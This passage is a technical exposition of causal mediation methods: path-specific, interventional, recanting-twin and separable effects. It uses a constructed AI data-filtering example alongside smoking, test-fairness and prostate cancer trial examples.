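Even if we knew every counterfactual average, each pathway's share of the total effect would depend on the order in which we switched the pathways on. To calculate the shares, we can start from Y(0), switch the four settings to 1 one at a time, and credit each pathway with the change its switch produces. There are 24 possible orders. Each pathway's effect has eight versions, one for every combination of the other three settings, so there are 4,096 ways to choose one version for each pathway. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) shows that only the 24 choices given by these orders always add up to the total effect. Measuring each pathway with all the others off is not one of those 24 choices.

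In the filtering example, only the two pathways through knowledge are active, so the effect can be divided between them in only two orders. The division above first removed the knowledge available for answering, then weakened recognition. If we reverse the order and still assume that filtering never adds knowledge, poorer recognition causes 9.6 harmful answers per 100 requests instead of 3.2, and missing knowledge prevents 17.6 instead of 11.2. Poorer recognition causes more harmful answers in this order because the model still has the knowledge to answer requests it fails to recognise.

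The number of decompositions grows quickly with the number of mediators, and three mediators in sequence give eight pathways and 40,320 decompositions. If there are two mediators and neither affects the other, there are three pathways and six decompositions, and all the effects are identifiable under the usual assumptions. With two mediators in sequence, Daniel and colleagues find that those assumptions identify 8 of the 32 versions. None of the eight is an effect along A → K → Y or A → K → M → Y, so each of the 24 decompositions contains at least two parts that the data cannot determine.

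Daniel and colleagues suggest reporting the average over all 24 decompositions and how much the results vary across them. They know of no experiment that would directly measure this average when there are two or more mediators. For the unidentified parts, they recommend recalculating the results under different assumed correlations between the first mediator's treated and untreated values.

The choice of order sometimes makes little difference. In data on 1,275 Russian men, Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg and divided this among pathways through body mass index and a liver enzyme. The eight estimates for the pathway through the enzyme alone ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, because there was little sign of interaction. Order is more likely to matter for filtering and recognition, since recognising a request prevents a harmful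 answer only if the model would otherwise have given one.

### Drawing the mediator at random

Many researchers avoid the recanting witness by estimating a different quantity, the *interventional effect*. It is defined by assigning each case a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution in a comparable group, instead of the value that case would have had. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, explain that natural effects start from the individual, while interventional effects start from subpopulations with the same background characteristics.

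Write G(a) for a random draw from the distribution of M(a). The interventional indirect effect is

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

This effect compares two policies that both filter the data. One then assigns recognition at the rate found in filtered models, and the other at the rate found in unfiltered models. The effect doesn't depend on what a particular filtered model would have recognised without filtering, so it is identifiable even with a recanting witness, provided that researchers have measured the witness and the other confounders.

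In the constructed example, filtering lowers recognition from 64% to 48%, and the interventional indirect effect is an increase of 4.5 harmful answers per 100 requests. The corresponding path-specific effect is smaller, between 0 and 3.2 depending on how filtered and unfiltered knowledge are paired. Filtered models that still know the subject actually recognise 80% of harmful requests. Random assignment of recognition gives them the general rate of 48%, so knowledge and failed recognition coincide more often. Random assignment also changes the total effect, so the interventional direct and indirect effects add up to a fall of 9.3 points instead of the actual 8.

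*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) raises a more serious objection. Miles proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has one, which he calls the *sharp null criterion*. Natural indirect effects meet this criterion, but interventional indirect effects can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect.

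A constructed case shows how they fail. Suppose that half of the training runs learn too little about the subject to answer any dangerous request. In these runs, filtering reduces knowledge further and lowers recognition from 90% to 10%, but no harmful answers result. The other runs know enough to answer even after filtering. They recognise half of the requests, with or without filtering, and answer all the others. Filtering therefore never produces a harmful answer by changing recognition. Overall recognition still falls from 70% to 30%, and the interventional calculation applies these rates to every run, including the ones that can answer, which yields an indirect effect of 20 harmful answers per 100 requests. In Miles's own counterexample, the false effect can come arbitrarily close to 25.

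If a developer could tell the two kinds of run apart using something recorded before filtering, drawing recognition separately within each kind would remove the error. But here the two kinds differ only in knowledge, which filtering has already changed. Miles examines two ways to make the draw depend on a variable that the treatment has changed. One still violates the criterion, and the other restores the natural effect, which brings back the original identification problem.

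VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this objection in 2017, in a passage that Miles quotes. They argue that such a result would occur "only in extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out is a further assumption. He also proves that, even with a version of that assumption, an interventional effect can have the wrong sign when every individual effect is in the same direction. This sign error matters more to a developer, who needs at least the direction to be right.

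Interventional and natural effects agree under some conditions. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) gives the absence of interaction between the witness and the mediator as one such condition. Miles proves a similar result, but notes that the natural effect is then identifiable too, so the interventional effect has no clear advantage. The condition is also implausible for filtering, where the harm from failed recognition depends on the model's knowledge. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, warn that applied researchers often interpret one kind of effect as the other, and they offer a statistical test that can detect when the two differ.

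The best defence of interventional effects is that they describe policies someone might carry out. *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) defines them by the hypothetical trial they imitate, and points out that such a trial could test all their assumptions. Miles accepts this reading and objects only to treating the result as evidence of a mechanism. For example, a developer might be deciding whether to add an external classifier that flags a fixed share of requests regardless of what the model knows. An interventional effect would be a reasonable guide to that decision, but it would not show how filtering had worked.

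### Recanting twins

Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, proposed randomising the witness instead of the mediator. Vo, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Recanting twins*, developed the idea and gave it its name. A *recanting twin*, T(a), is a random draw from the distribution of K(a) among cases with the same background characteristics. It replaces the witness in one of its two roles, so that the real variable never has to take two values at once. The two disputed pathways then have these effects:

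- A → K → Y: E[Y(0, K(1), M(1, T(1)))] − E[Y(0, K(0), M(1, T(1)))]
- A → K → M → Y: E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, K(1)))] − E[Y(0, T(0), M(1, K(0)))]

In the expression for A → K → Y, recognition depends on the twin, and only the knowledge used in answering changes. In the expression for A → K → M → Y, answering depends on the twin, and only the knowledge used in recognition changes. The other two pathways keep their ordinary path-specific effects. The four effects and a remainder add up to the total effect, and the remainder is zero if K is not a recanting witness.

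The filtering example gives the following results, in harmful answers per 100 requests. The path-specific rows assume that filtering never adds knowledge. In the interventional row, the missing-knowledge column shows the direct effect.

| | Missing knowledge | Poorer recognition | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific, answering knowledge removed first | −11.2 | +3.2 | none | −8.0 |
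| Path-specific, recognition weakened first | −17.6 | +9.6 | none | −8.0 |
| Interventional | −13.8 | +4.5 | none | −9.3 |
| Recanting twins | −16.3 | +7.0 | +1.3 | −8.0 |

Recanting-twin effects meet a version of Miles's objection adapted to pathways. Díaz proves that each effect is zero when its pathway does nothing for any individual. Each effect also has the right sign when its pathway acts in the same direction for everyone. The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. Their closest comparison in the table is the row where recognition is weakened first, and they understate both effects in that row.

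*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a pathway could help some individuals and harm others. In four scenarios with a continuous mediator, twin effects and natural path-specific effects ranked the pathways differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. They differed in sign for the pathway through the witness alone in 8.1% to 27.5% of settings, and for the pathway through both variables in 18.4% to 36.7%. Le and colleagues did not base the settings on a real application, so these percentages do not predict error rates in practice, but they show that ranking pathways by twin effects can be badly wrong.

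Disagreement became more common as the correlation between the witness's treated and untreated values became more negative. For filtering, a positive correlation seems more likely, because the more knowledge of a subject a model has without filtering, the more it probably retains with filtering. But no experiment on the original variables can measure this correlation, and the size of the remainder did not predict disagreement. For outcomes with two values, such as harmful or harmless, Le and colleagues derive limits on how much a twin effect can differ from its natural counterpart. Developers who report twin effects should also report these limits, especially if they want to decide which pathway matters more.

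## Theory: splitting the treatment instead of fixing the mediator

Natural, interventional and recanting-twin effects all keep the treatment whole and give the mediator or the witness a value it would not otherwise have had. In 2010, Robins and Richardson proposed splitting the treatment without intervening on the mediator. The idea came out of a long argument with Pearl. Robins first sketched it in 2005 while commenting on a talk by Pearl about natural effects, and Robins, Richardson and Pearl (2010) discuss it on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*.

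Pearl often defends natural effects by describing a change someone might really make, such as removing a drug's side effect. Robins and colleagues point out that these changes are made to the treatment, never directly to the mediator. If natural effects are worth knowing because of such changes, researchers could define the effects in terms of those changes and drop the cross-world counterfactual.

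### The nicotine-free cigarette

The standard example is a trial that randomly assigns smokers to carry on smoking (A = 1) or quit (A = 0). M is high blood pressure six months later, and Y is a heart attack within the year. Nicotine-free cigarettes are about to go on sale, and health officials want to know how many heart attacks would occur if every smoker switched to them instead of quitting.

A cigarette delivers nicotine, N, and other constituents, O. The *expanded graph* puts these two components between the treatment and everything it affects:

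- A → N → M → Y
- A → O → Y

The arrows from A to N and O are deterministic, because a smoker in the trial receives both components and a quitter receives neither. The graph has no arrow directly from N to Y and none from O to M. These two absences are the *isolation conditions*, which require each component to act only along its assigned pathway. Here they mean that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other constituents do not affect blood pressure. Robins and colleagues assume this for the sake of the example and do not present it as established physiology.

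The natural direct effect depends on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a person who smokes but has the blood pressure they would have had after quitting. No trial that assigns smoking and blood pressure can produce this outcome. But if the isolation conditions hold for every individual, it equals Y(n=0, o=1), the outcome for the same person smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. This outcome can be observed in one person because each component takes a single value.

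A trial of the components would have four arms. The percentages below are invented.

| Arm | Nicotine | Other constituents | High blood pressure | Heart attacks | In the original trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting | off | off | 30% | 3.2% | yes |
| Ordinary cigarettes | on | on | 50% | 7.0% | yes |
| Nicotine-free cigarettes | off | on | 30% | 5.8% | no |
| Nicotine patch | on | off | 50% | 4.0% | no |

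The *separable direct effect* is the effect of the other constituents with nicotine held fixed. With nicotine off, it is 5.8 − 3.2 = 2.6 percentage points. The *separable indirect effect* is the effect of nicotine with the other constituents held fixed. With the other constituents on, it is 7.0 − 5.8 = 1.2 points. The two effects add up to the total effect of 3.8 points.

Switching the components on in the opposite order gives 0.8 points for nicotine and 3.0 for the rest, so the results still depend on the order even when the treatment is split. Splitting does make the choice of order easier to understand. Removing nicotine from cigarettes would prevent 1.2 heart attacks per 100 smokers, while wearing a nicotine patch would cause an extra 0.8 per 100 quitters.

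### Filling in the missing arms

The original trial contains only two of the four arms. To predict the nicotine-free arm from them, researchers need two assumptions:

- **Mediator condition:** among people who receive no nicotine, the other constituents do not change how common high blood pressure is.
- **Outcome condition:** among people who receive the other constituents and have the same blood pressure status, heart attacks are equally common with and without nicotine.

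The prediction then takes three lines.

1. E[Y(n=0, o=1)] = Σₘ E[Y(n=0, o=1) | M(n=0, o=1) = m] × P(M(n=0, o=1) = m). This line sorts the nicotine-free arm by blood pressure and needs no assumption.
2. = Σₘ E[Y(n=1, o=1) | M(n=1, o=1) = m] × P(M(n=0, o=0) = m). The outcome condition justifies the new first factor and the mediator condition the new second one.
3. = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0). People with both components are the trial's smokers, and people with neither are its quitters.

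Suppose 4% of smokers with normal blood pressure have a heart attack, as do 10% of those with high blood pressure. Since 30% of quitters have high blood pressure, the predicted heart attack rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%.

Line 3 is the mediation formula again, but for separable effects it describes a group of people smoking a new product and relies on the mediator and outcome conditions. When the same formula is used for natural effects, it describes people who are somehow both smokers and quitters, and it relies on cross-world independence.

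A trial could refute those conditions once the new product exists. If 7% of people assigned to nicotine-free cigarettes had heart attacks, and chance could not explain the difference from the predicted 5.8%, at least one condition would be false. Measuring their blood pressure would help show which. Robins and colleagues also mention a six-arm trial, which adds the two original arms to the four component arms. If ordinary smokers fared differently from people given nicotine and the other constituents separately, the split would have left something out.

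The outcome condition requires more than isolation, because it can fail even when nicotine has no direct effect on the heart. Suppose a family history of heart disease makes both high blood pressure and heart attacks more likely, and nicotine raises blood pressure in many people without that history. Smokers with high blood pressure would then have a lower average risk of heart attack on ordinary cigarettes than on nicotine-free ones, because a smaller share of them would have the family history.

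The river blindness studies have a subtler version of this problem. Robins and colleagues show that one well-defined component is enough, because the original treatment can stand in for the other. Here that component is access to the clinic, which does not influence who takes ivermectin, provided that people decide before they hear about the clinic. But people's unmeasured readiness to accept treatment still makes the formula wrong for one missing arm, people outside the trial who gain access to the clinic. A four-arm trial would measure that arm directly.

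Splitting the treatment only requires researchers to record the mediator in each arm. They don't have to set it, or even say what setting it would mean. This is a practical advantage when the mediator is something like a model's recognition of harmful requests, which is much easier to test than to fix at a chosen value.

### The theorem on path-specific effects

Robins and colleagues extend the cigarette example to any causal graph without loops. They insert a separate component of the treatment into each arrow from the treatment to a variable it directly affects. If none of the chosen pathways starts with the same arrow as an excluded pathway, there is no recanting witness, and two results follow.

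The first is that each person's path-specific counterfactual equals their outcome when the components that begin the chosen pathways are on and all the others are off. This replaces a nested expression of hypothetical values with the result of an ordinary intervention.

The second result gives a formula, for graphs in which researchers have measured every variable. The joint probability of the variables under this intervention is a product with one factor for each variable:

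P(variable | its other direct causes, A = the setting of its component).

Variables that the treatment doesn't affect directly have no A in their factor. The mediation formula is the simplest case, with A = 0 in the factor for blood pressure and A = 1 in the factor for heart attacks.

If there are hidden variables, the link still holds in a weaker form. The path-specific effect can be identified from the data exactly when the effect of the matching intervention on components can. Neither can be identified if blood pressure and heart attacks have a hidden common cause, like the family history above. A four-arm trial would solve this by measuring the missing arms directly. If isolation also held for every individual, the trial's results would give the natural direct effect.

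The case is different when there is a recanting witness. Suppose smoking also causes inflammation, L, which both raises blood pressure and damages the heart. There are three theories about which component causes the inflammation, and the effect of the other constituents with nicotine off means something different under each.

| Cause of inflammation | Pathways in the effect of the other constituents | Can the two original arms supply it? |
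|---|---|---|
| Nicotine only | A → Y | yes |
| Other constituents only | A → Y, A → L → Y, A → L → M → Y | yes |
| Both | matches no set of pathways | no |

The formulas for the first two theories differ only in whether they use the inflammation rate among quitters or smokers. Under the third theory, a nicotine-free cigarette produces a level of inflammation that neither smoking nor quitting would. A four-arm trial could still measure the resulting heart attacks, but the answer would not correspond to any counterfactual in the original graph.

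The natural direct effect matches no arm under any of the three theories, because it requires a person whose heart is exposed to a smoker's inflammation while their blood pressure responds to a quitter's. Splitting the cigarette into nicotine and the rest therefore replaces the natural effect with an effect that a trial can estimate, but the recanting witness problem remains for the natural effect itself.

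The trial could also help decide between the theories, since the first two each predict a definite result for the nicotine-free arm. If neither prediction were right, both components might cause inflammation, but an unmeasured confounder could also produce the mismatch.

Splitting the treatment into more components sometimes helps. If tar caused the inflammation, nicotine acted directly only on blood pressure, and the remaining constituents acted directly only on the heart, there would be three components and eight possible arms. The original two arms would be enough to predict the other six. Robins and colleagues accept that when a treatment affects many variables, investigators are unlikely to believe that each component directly affects only one of them. In that case, the graph with one component per arrow may only be a device for deriving formulas.

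### Splits that exist only on paper

One can define two components for any treatment. Robins and colleagues give a trivial construction by defining N and O as two copies of A. Since both copies always equal A in the data, the data automatically satisfy the independence relations that the expanded graph implies. This agreement gives no evidence about what would happen if N and O took different values, because they never differ in the data.

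They reply that N and O must be real things that someone could supply or withhold. Nobody could run the four-arm trial, even in principle, without knowing what the components are. Wu and Wang set the same requirement and add that separable effects avoid cross-world definitions only when they meet it. Nicotine meets it easily, but it is much less clear whether a treatment such as gender does, and work on test fairness shows how hard that question can become.

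In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu study exam questions that favour one group over another among students of equal ability. One example, from an American college admissions test in the 1980s, was a question about basketball that about 27% more boys than girls answered correctly. Some statisticians hold that only things people can manipulate are causes, and that asking how a girl would have answered had she been a boy therefore has no clear meaning. Pearl and others allow such questions if a causal model defines the hypothetical change. Suk and Lyu side with the first group and replace gender with one of its components, exposure to male-dominated sports. An experimenter could change this exposure by giving some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball and other students an irrelevant lesson.

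For this to work with ordinary exam data, every boy must have had high exposure and every girl low exposure. Suk and Lyu think this probably held in the 1980s. They defend it more generally by treating gender as a social category that consists of roles, expectations and experiences, so that exposure is part of gender. That may justify calling exposure a component, but it doesn't show that every girl had the same amount of it. Girls who played basketball would be exceptions. Suk and Lyu suggest analysing such data as a treatment with several categories, since the data include some of the missing combinations of gender and exposure. But girls who chose to play may differ from other girls in further ways, so those combinations can't be treated as arms of a randomised trial.

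Another of Suk and Lyu's examples needs two components. An algebra question in a 2019 New York state exam required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three, which put students still learning English at a disadvantage. Suk and Lyu divide English-learner status into knowledge of English words, which affects the answer directly, and understanding of lessons taught in English, which affects it through algebra ability. A school could vary the first by teaching the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-" shortly before the test, and the second by teaching mathematics in the student's own language.

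The isolation condition is plausible for the lesson on prefixes, because a few minutes of vocabulary teaching cannot make up for years of missed algebra. It is less plausible for the vocabulary differences in the exam data, because students who know fewer English words probably also learned less from English-language textbooks. So the component that a trial could vary is not quite the one that differs between the groups.

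In their application to real data from 2,200 American adults, Suk and Lyu barely split the treatment. The treatment is English-language background and its component is vocabulary, but they measure both with a single variable, whether a person scored above half marks on a vocabulary test. They find effects on two mathematics questions worded with terms such as "dozen" (p = 0.003 and p = 0.012). This is decent evidence that people with better vocabularies did better on those questions after adjustment for ability, income and education. The analysis cannot separate vocabulary from anything else that accompanies an English-speaking background, because it assumes that vocabulary and background coincide.

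### Whether the parts measure mediation

Even when the treatment can really be split, the separable indirect effect may not measure how much of the treatment's effect passes through the mediator. Chen and Lin argue this in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, using Miles's criterion that an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has one. The separable indirect effect meets this criterion if the isolation conditions hold for every individual, because it then equals the natural indirect effect. It can violate the criterion if the conditions hold only on average.

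The difference matters because trials measure averages. For example, nicotine might change which smokers are sensitive to high blood pressure without changing how many are. The mediator and outcome conditions could then both hold, and the four-arm trial would match the expanded graph's predictions, even though nicotine was directly affecting some people's hearts. Robins and colleagues agree that no experiment can fully verify the individual version. Chen and Lin conclude that a separable effect can be testable or guaranteed to measure mediation, but not both. They also conclude that the individual conditions are even stronger than those usually assumed for natural effects.

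Their other objection concerns variables that the treatment changes and that influence both the mediator and the outcome. Their example is prenatal care, which may prevent premature birth partly by preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Good care also reduces smoking. Smoking makes premature birth more likely but, according to many studies, makes pre-eclampsia less likely. The full indirect effect through pre-eclampsia has to include the cases of pre-eclampsia that arise because women stopped smoking.

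Chen and Lin divide prenatal care into three components: help with smoking and health education, early assessment and prevention of pre-eclampsia, and everything else. Using other researchers' estimates of path-specific effects, they attribute a 0.7% reduction in the odds of premature birth to the first component, a statistically insignificant 0.06% increase to the second, and a 54.3% reduction to the third. None of these is the effect through pre-eclampsia, because the second component omits the part that runs through smoking, and the first combines that part with smoking's direct harm.

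This objection is correct about mediation, but it does not make the component effects useless. A health service deciding whether to fund help with smoking needs to know the whole effect of that help, by whatever route. The split itself is the weaker point in the example. The women received care as a bundle, and health education could easily change diet or attendance at check-ups as well as smoking. The figure of 0.7% describes a real programme only if that programme does not affect the birth through diet or check-ups.

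Chen and Lin propose returning to the natural effect and assuming that treatment and mediator do not interact on average among people with the same background and the same untreated mediator value. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect, which researchers can estimate despite the smoking variable if they have measured the confounders. Chen and Lin also report an error in Miles's proof that interventional effects measure mediation under this assumption, and give a counterexample. But no experiment can test the assumption, and it would be a poor assumption wherever the treatment changes how much the mediator affects the outcome. Chen and Lin also consider separable effects valuable in practice because researchers can test them and explain them easily.

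Wu and Wang object to presenting separable effects as a general replacement for natural ones. They classify a separable effect as a comparison of average outcomes under interventions that people could carry out, and a natural effect as one that concerns a combination of hypothetical worlds. In their view, the two answer different questions and neither is preferable in general. Robins and colleagues largely accept the distinction. They consider their theory complete without natural effects, and argue that someone interested in a policy can estimate its effect without asking whether it equals a natural one.

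That argument is enough for the officials considering nicotine-free cigarettes. They need the 5.8%, and a four-arm trial would estimate it even if nicotine harmed the heart in ways unrelated to blood pressure. A physiologist who wants to know how much of smoking's harm passes through blood pressure could learn this from the same trial only if each component acted solely through its own pathway in every smoker. The physiologist would have to argue for that assumption from what is known about nicotine and the heart.

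## A clinical trial: separable effects when one event rules out another

The cigarette trial was hypothetical, but researchers have also split the treatment in a real trial of an oestrogen drug against prostate cancer. The mediator, death from other causes, is unusual because a man who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of prostate cancer. A *competing event* is one that makes the event of interest impossible, much as a refusal rules out a harmful answer to the same request.

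Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, introduce the problem with an invented three-year trial of 2,000 patients.

| After three years | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 100 | 200 |
| Died of another cause | 150 | 50 |
| Alive | 750 | 750 |

The total effect on death from prostate cancer is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the treatment appears to halve the risk. But it also caused 100 extra deaths from other causes, leaving the same number of patients alive in both arms. Some of the patients who died of other causes might otherwise have died of prostate cancer. Even a drug that did nothing to tumours could reduce cancer deaths by killing patients sooner.

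Researchers often compare hazards instead, meaning the rates of cancer death among patients who are still alive. This doesn't solve the problem, because once the treatment has influenced who survives, the survivors in the two arms may differ in ways other than their treatment.

### Two older answers

One older approach is to estimate how the treatment would affect cancer deaths if nobody died of anything else. This is a controlled direct effect, with the competing event set to "never". In the illustration, among patients who did not die of other causes, 100 of the 850 treated (11.8%) and 200 of the 950 untreated (21.1%) died of prostate cancer. The difference of 9.3 points equals the controlled effect only if the patients who died of other causes would have had the same risk of dying of prostate cancer as the rest.

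Stensrud and colleagues object that nobody has proposed an intervention that would prevent all other deaths, so it is unclear what the effect refers to, and no trial could check it. Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events*, still consider the effect a natural quantity for studying the causes of a disease, or for comparing populations in which other deaths are more or less common. It is much less useful to a patient choosing a treatment, because that patient will still be at risk of heart disease.

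The other approach considers only patients who would avoid death from other causes whether treated or not. The effect in this group is the *survivor average causal effect*. Competing events don't complicate its interpretation, because nobody in the group has one. However, membership depends on a cross-world question, namely what would happen to the same patient both with and without treatment. In the illustration, 85% of patients avoid death from other causes if treated and 95% if untreated, so between 80% and 85% of patients belong to the group. No trial could show which patients these are, and a doctor could not tell whether the result applied to a particular patient.

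### The separable effects and their conditions

Stensrud and colleagues instead split the treatment A into two components, which the trial does not vary separately. C acts on prostate cancer, and V acts on deaths from other causes. Y is death from prostate cancer, and D is death from another cause. Y(c, v) is the value of Y when C is set to c and V is set to v.

- The **separable direct effect** is P(Y(c=1, v) = 1) − P(Y(c=0, v) = 1), the effect of the cancer component with the other component fixed.
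- The **separable indirect effect** is P(Y(c, v=1) = 1) − P(Y(c, v=0) = 1), the effect of the other component with the cancer component fixed.

The total effect equals the direct effect with v = 0 plus the indirect effect with c = 1. It also equals the direct effect with v = 1 plus the indirect effect with c = 0.

The words "direct" and "indirect" are justified only under two isolation conditions:

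- C affects deaths from other causes only by changing who has already died of prostate cancer.
- V affects deaths from prostate cancer only by changing who has already died of another cause.

In the expanded graph, the treatment reaches prostate cancer death by two routes, A → C → Y and A → V → D → Y.

The original trial has only two of the four possible arms, and predicting outcomes in the other two requires two *dismissible component conditions*. They apply versions of the mediator and outcome conditions from the cigarette example to each short interval of follow-up. Let Yₛ equal 1 if the patient has died of prostate cancer by the end of interval s, let Dₛ equal 1 if the patient has died of another cause by then, and let L be the patient's characteristics before treatment. By convention, deaths from other causes come before prostate cancer deaths within each interval.

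**Condition 1.** Among patients with the same characteristics who are still alive, V does not change the risk of dying of prostate cancer in the next interval:

P(Yₛ(c, 1) = 1 | Dₛ(c, 1) = 0, Yₛ₋₁(c, 1) = 0, L = l) = P(Yₛ(c, 0) = 1 | Dₛ(c, 0) = 0, Yₛ₋₁(c, 0) = 0, L = l).

**Condition 2.** Among such patients, C does not change the risk of dying of another cause in the next interval:

P(Dₛ(1, v) = 1 | Dₛ₋₁(1, v) = 0, Yₛ₋₁(1, v) = 0, L = l) = P(Dₛ(0, v) = 1 | Dₛ₋₁(0, v) = 0, Yₛ₋₁(0, v) = 0, L = l).

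The trial supplies the two risks that the prediction needs:

- pₛ(a, l) = P(Yₛ = 1 | Dₛ = 0, Yₛ₋₁ = 0, A = a, L = l), the risk of cancer death in arm a
- qₛ(a, l) = P(Dₛ = 1 | Dₛ₋₁ = 0, Yₛ₋₁ = 0, A = a, L = l), the risk of other death in arm a

If the treatment was randomised, both conditions hold and each kind of patient appears in both arms, the identification formula is

P(Y(c, v) = 1) = Σₗ P(L = l) × Σₛ pₛ(c, l) × [1 − qₛ(v, l)] × Πⱼ [1 − pⱼ(c, l)] × [1 − qⱼ(v, l)],

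where Πⱼ multiplies over all the intervals before s. To die of prostate cancer in interval s, a patient must survive both risks in every earlier interval, escape other death in this one, and then die of the cancer. The formula takes every cancer risk from the arm matching c and every other risk from the arm matching v.

### The illustration worked through

If we treat the three years as one interval and there are no covariates, the formula reduces to the share of patients who don't die of other causes multiplied by the risk of cancer death among them.

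| Cancer component | Other component | Escape other death | Cancer risk among them | Die of prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.85 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| on | off | 0.95 | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| off | on | 0.85 | 0.211 | 0.179 |
| off | off | 0.95 | 0.211 | 0.200 |

A treatment with only the cancer component would give a risk of 0.112. The total effect of −0.100 splits into a direct effect of 0.112 − 0.200 = −0.088 and an indirect effect of 0.100 − 0.112 = −0.012. Taking the components in the other order gives a direct effect of −0.079 and an indirect effect of −0.021. Either way, roughly four fifths or more of the apparent benefit comes from the effect on the cancer.

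Using a single interval exaggerates the indirect effect because it places all deaths from other causes before all cancer deaths, giving them the most opportunity to prevent cancer deaths. If both kinds of death occurred at constant rates throughout the three years, the same totals would give a risk of 0.106 with only the cancer component on, and the split in the first order would be −0.094 and −0.006. A real analysis therefore needs the dates of the deaths as well as their number.

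It also needs the common causes of the two kinds of death. Stensrud and colleagues give smoking as an example. Suppose that half of the patients in each arm smoke and that all deaths from other causes occur among smokers. In the treated arm, prostate cancer kills 70 of the 350 smokers who don't die of other causes and 30 of the 500 non-smokers. In the untreated arm, it kills 150 of the 450 smokers who don't die of other causes and 50 of the 500 non-smokers. These figures reproduce the totals in the illustration.

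With only the cancer component on, 450 smokers would survive other causes of death, and 20% of them would die of prostate cancer, as would 6% of the 500 non-smokers. That makes 120 prostate cancer deaths instead of 112. The direct effect is therefore −0.080 and the indirect effect −0.020. The simple calculation understates the indirect effect because the extra deaths from other causes occur among the patients most likely to die of prostate cancer.

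Unmeasured causes of only one kind of death do not violate the conditions, but they prevent the hazards from being interpreted causally. Stensrud and colleagues therefore define the separable effects as differences in risk.

### The DES trial

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is an oestrogen. Doctors think it reduces deaths from prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone, and increases deaths from cardiovascular disease by stimulating the production of clotting factors.

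The trial randomly assigned 502 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of DES. Stensrud and colleagues compared the 125 patients on the high dose with the 127 on the placebo, using monthly intervals over three years. They adjusted for age group, daily activity, haemoglobin level and previous cardiovascular disease.

They estimated the risk under a hypothetical drug that acts on prostate cancer as DES does but does not affect deaths from other causes. One method modelled deaths from prostate cancer and from other causes, then put the results into the formula. The other modelled only deaths from other causes (and dropout where needed), then reweighted the DES patients so that they avoided death from other causes at the same rate as the placebo arm. The table gives the three-year risk of death from prostate cancer, with 95% confidence intervals.

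| Treatment | Modelling both kinds of death | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24) |
| DES without its effect on other deaths | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.26) |
| Placebo | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.28) | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.35) |

The direct effect is −0.06 by the first method and −0.05 by the second, and the indirect effect is −0.01 by both. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that DES reduced prostate cancer deaths mostly by suppressing testosterone, and not simply because patients died of something else.

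Martinussen and Stensrud (2020), in *Estimation of Separable Direct and Indirect Effects in Continuous Time*, reanalysed the same two arms with a method that tolerates some modelling errors. In a randomised trial where dropout is unrelated to the covariates, the method needs a correct model for only one of the two kinds of death. At 40 months, they estimated a direct effect of −0.09 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.01) and an indirect effect of about −0.01. The preprint gives the interval for the indirect effect as −0.05 to −0.03, which is probably a misprint because it excludes the estimate.

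Valtanen and colleagues also reanalysed these patients and attributed only a very small part of the benefit to extra deaths from other causes. Across the three analyses, the result depends little on the statistical model. But all three use the same 252 patients and the same four kinds of covariate, so an unrecorded illness that contributed to both kinds of death could bias them all.

The trial is also small for this purpose. Martinussen and Stensrud report a hazard ratio for DES against placebo of 0.74 for prostate cancer death (0.45 to 1.21) and 1.17 for other death (0.82 to 1.66). Both intervals include 1, so the data are consistent with DES having little effect on other deaths, in which case we would expect a small indirect effect. The trial moderately supports a direct benefit, but it was not a demanding test of whether the method can separate two large effects.

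### Why the split is credible for DES and not for statins

The best argument for splitting DES comes from treatments outside the trial. Doctors can already lower testosterone without giving oestrogen, by castration or with drugs called LHRH antagonists. These treatments resemble DES with only its cancer component. To isolate the other component, Stensrud and colleagues suggest giving DES together with testosterone, which would cancel the testosterone suppression and leave the effects of oestrogen. A trial could therefore compare all four combinations of the two components, at least approximately.

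These substitutes also help researchers see where the dismissible component conditions could fail. If low testosterone itself damaged the heart, the cancer component would affect other deaths directly, and the second condition would fail. Patients given an LHRH antagonist would then die of other causes more often than we would predict from the original trial.

Statins' effects on death and dementia are much harder to separate. Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces deaths from cardiovascular disease and may also prevent dementia by protecting the brain's small blood vessels. Death is a competing event for dementia. Both effects appear to work through lower cholesterol, so there is no obvious ingredient to remove.

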